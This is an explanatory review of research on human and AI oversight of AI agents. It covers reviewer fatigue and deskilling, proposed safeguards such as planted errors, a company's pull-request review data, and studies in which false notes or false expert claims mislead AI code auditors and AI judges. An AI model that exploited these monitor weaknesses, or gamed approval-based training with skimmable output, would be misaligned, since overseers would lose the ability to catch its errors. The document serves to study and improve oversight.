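In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Users want the task finished but also have to monitor the agent. They cannot read everything it produces, so they approve quickly or rely on shortcuts. They also lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge expected plant operators would.

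Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more of them without anyone intending it. By contrast, the controller in Bainbridge's plant did not change in response to what an inattentive operator let through.

Only part of the argument rests on evidence about agents. The main source is an exploratory study of developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Mitchell and colleagues report its finding that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite a developer's blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. These show that some people find the work dull, but not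 how common this is.

Their evidence for the loss of skill comes from other settings, including the Polish colonoscopy study, a review of students who used chatbots, and brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model. None of these tracked whether people who supervise agents get worse at it. The analogy is reasonable, because people who stop writing code lose practice. But reading an agent's code may also teach a developer something, and only a study over time could show which effect is larger. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the training loop "potential".

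They expect some readers to object that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as they happen. They propose changes to both the software and the organisations that use it:

| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, and must verify a risky step before it goes ahead |
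| Fewer, better decisions | The agent has fixed limits, submits related changes together, and leaves routine checks to software |
| Monitoring reviewers | Employers plant known errors, and watch for review times that fall while approvals stay constant |
| Training | Staff regularly do the work without AI and learn to notice when their attention is fading |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs |
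| Job design | Reviewers have the right expertise, do not gain from approving, and have no output targets that punish careful review |

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures, but older studies support some of them. Breaks restored the performance of Mackworth's observers, and training about automation bias partly helped Skitka's crews. Anthropic's figures fit the second row of the table, since users objected to plans far more often than to single commands. However, a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind, not because she has found a mistake.

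Planted errors are probably the most useful item on the list, because they let an employer measure the share of mistakes that reviewers miss. Airport security already does this by inserting images of threats into baggage X-rays. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff. They also concede that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

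### A company that doubled its output

The best record of how review changes at work comes from a software company. In June 2025 its technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

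| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review.

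He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed roughly constant, falling slightly. They found no sign that developers had to fix AI-written changes unusually often in the following two weeks. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not show that people reviewed as well as before.

A merge rate measures the share of changes that reviewers let through, so it would stay high if they approved everything. People reverse a change only after they notice a fault and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never be reversed. He and colleagues add that their measures miss defects and service failures, and that developers may have given AI the safer changes. The lost reviews may also have seldom caught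 anything, in which case skipping them did little harm. The company could find out only by planting known faults and counting how many reached the product.

There is also little sign in the figures that reviewers trusted AI too much; it looks more like they ran out of time. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. After the mandate, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Late in the study, management also began letting software approve some changes automatically, and telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not have reversed that decision.

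Studies of other projects had mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who used AI than with how reviewers treated the code. Among developers who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. These developers already worked with less review than most at that point in 2024.

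*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without any explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four out of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although agents' work was merged faster. The extra comments may mean that reviewers paid closer attention, or just that the code needed more discussion.

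### Whether AI reviewers escape the problem

AI reviewers don't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment the automated check blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. But two papers from late 2026 found that language models often defer to someone else's wrong conclusion.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to find security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code. They used 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one, and ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations. Some audits included notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Liu and Gao had falsified some of these notes to claim that a safety check existed when it did not, or was missing when it was there. The models could have checked either claim against the code they were given.

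False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false assurances. Models told that a check was missing tended to look for it and find it, but those told that a check existed often did not look. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points.

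Liu and Gao found that telling the models to be careful did not reliably work, and the best instruction failed on new code. They had more success with a separate step in which the model checked each note against the code and then saw which claims had failed. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an agent had completed a task. Adding one false sentence, which said that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion, overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten.

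In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but failed the agent anyway because of the note. In 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models among the four judges likewise investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred. Some people in the life-support experiments also opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. The comparison with people is rough because another language model classified the judges' reversals, and a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer.

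The two papers differ on which false claims do more damage. Liu and Gao's models were more easily misled by false assurances, while Brown's judges, on four of five task sets, were more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work. This may be because a model can refute "this check is missing" by finding the check, but cannot so easily refute a vague claim that some requirement is unmet.

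A company that uses one AI to screen work and another to judge it could hide the first AI's verdict from the second until the second has reached its own. The EU's AI Act similarly requires two people to verify a face recognition match separately. But the first verdict can also be right. The simple remedies that Brown and colleagues tried reduced the harmful reversals but didn't eliminate them, and also discarded some helpful corrections.
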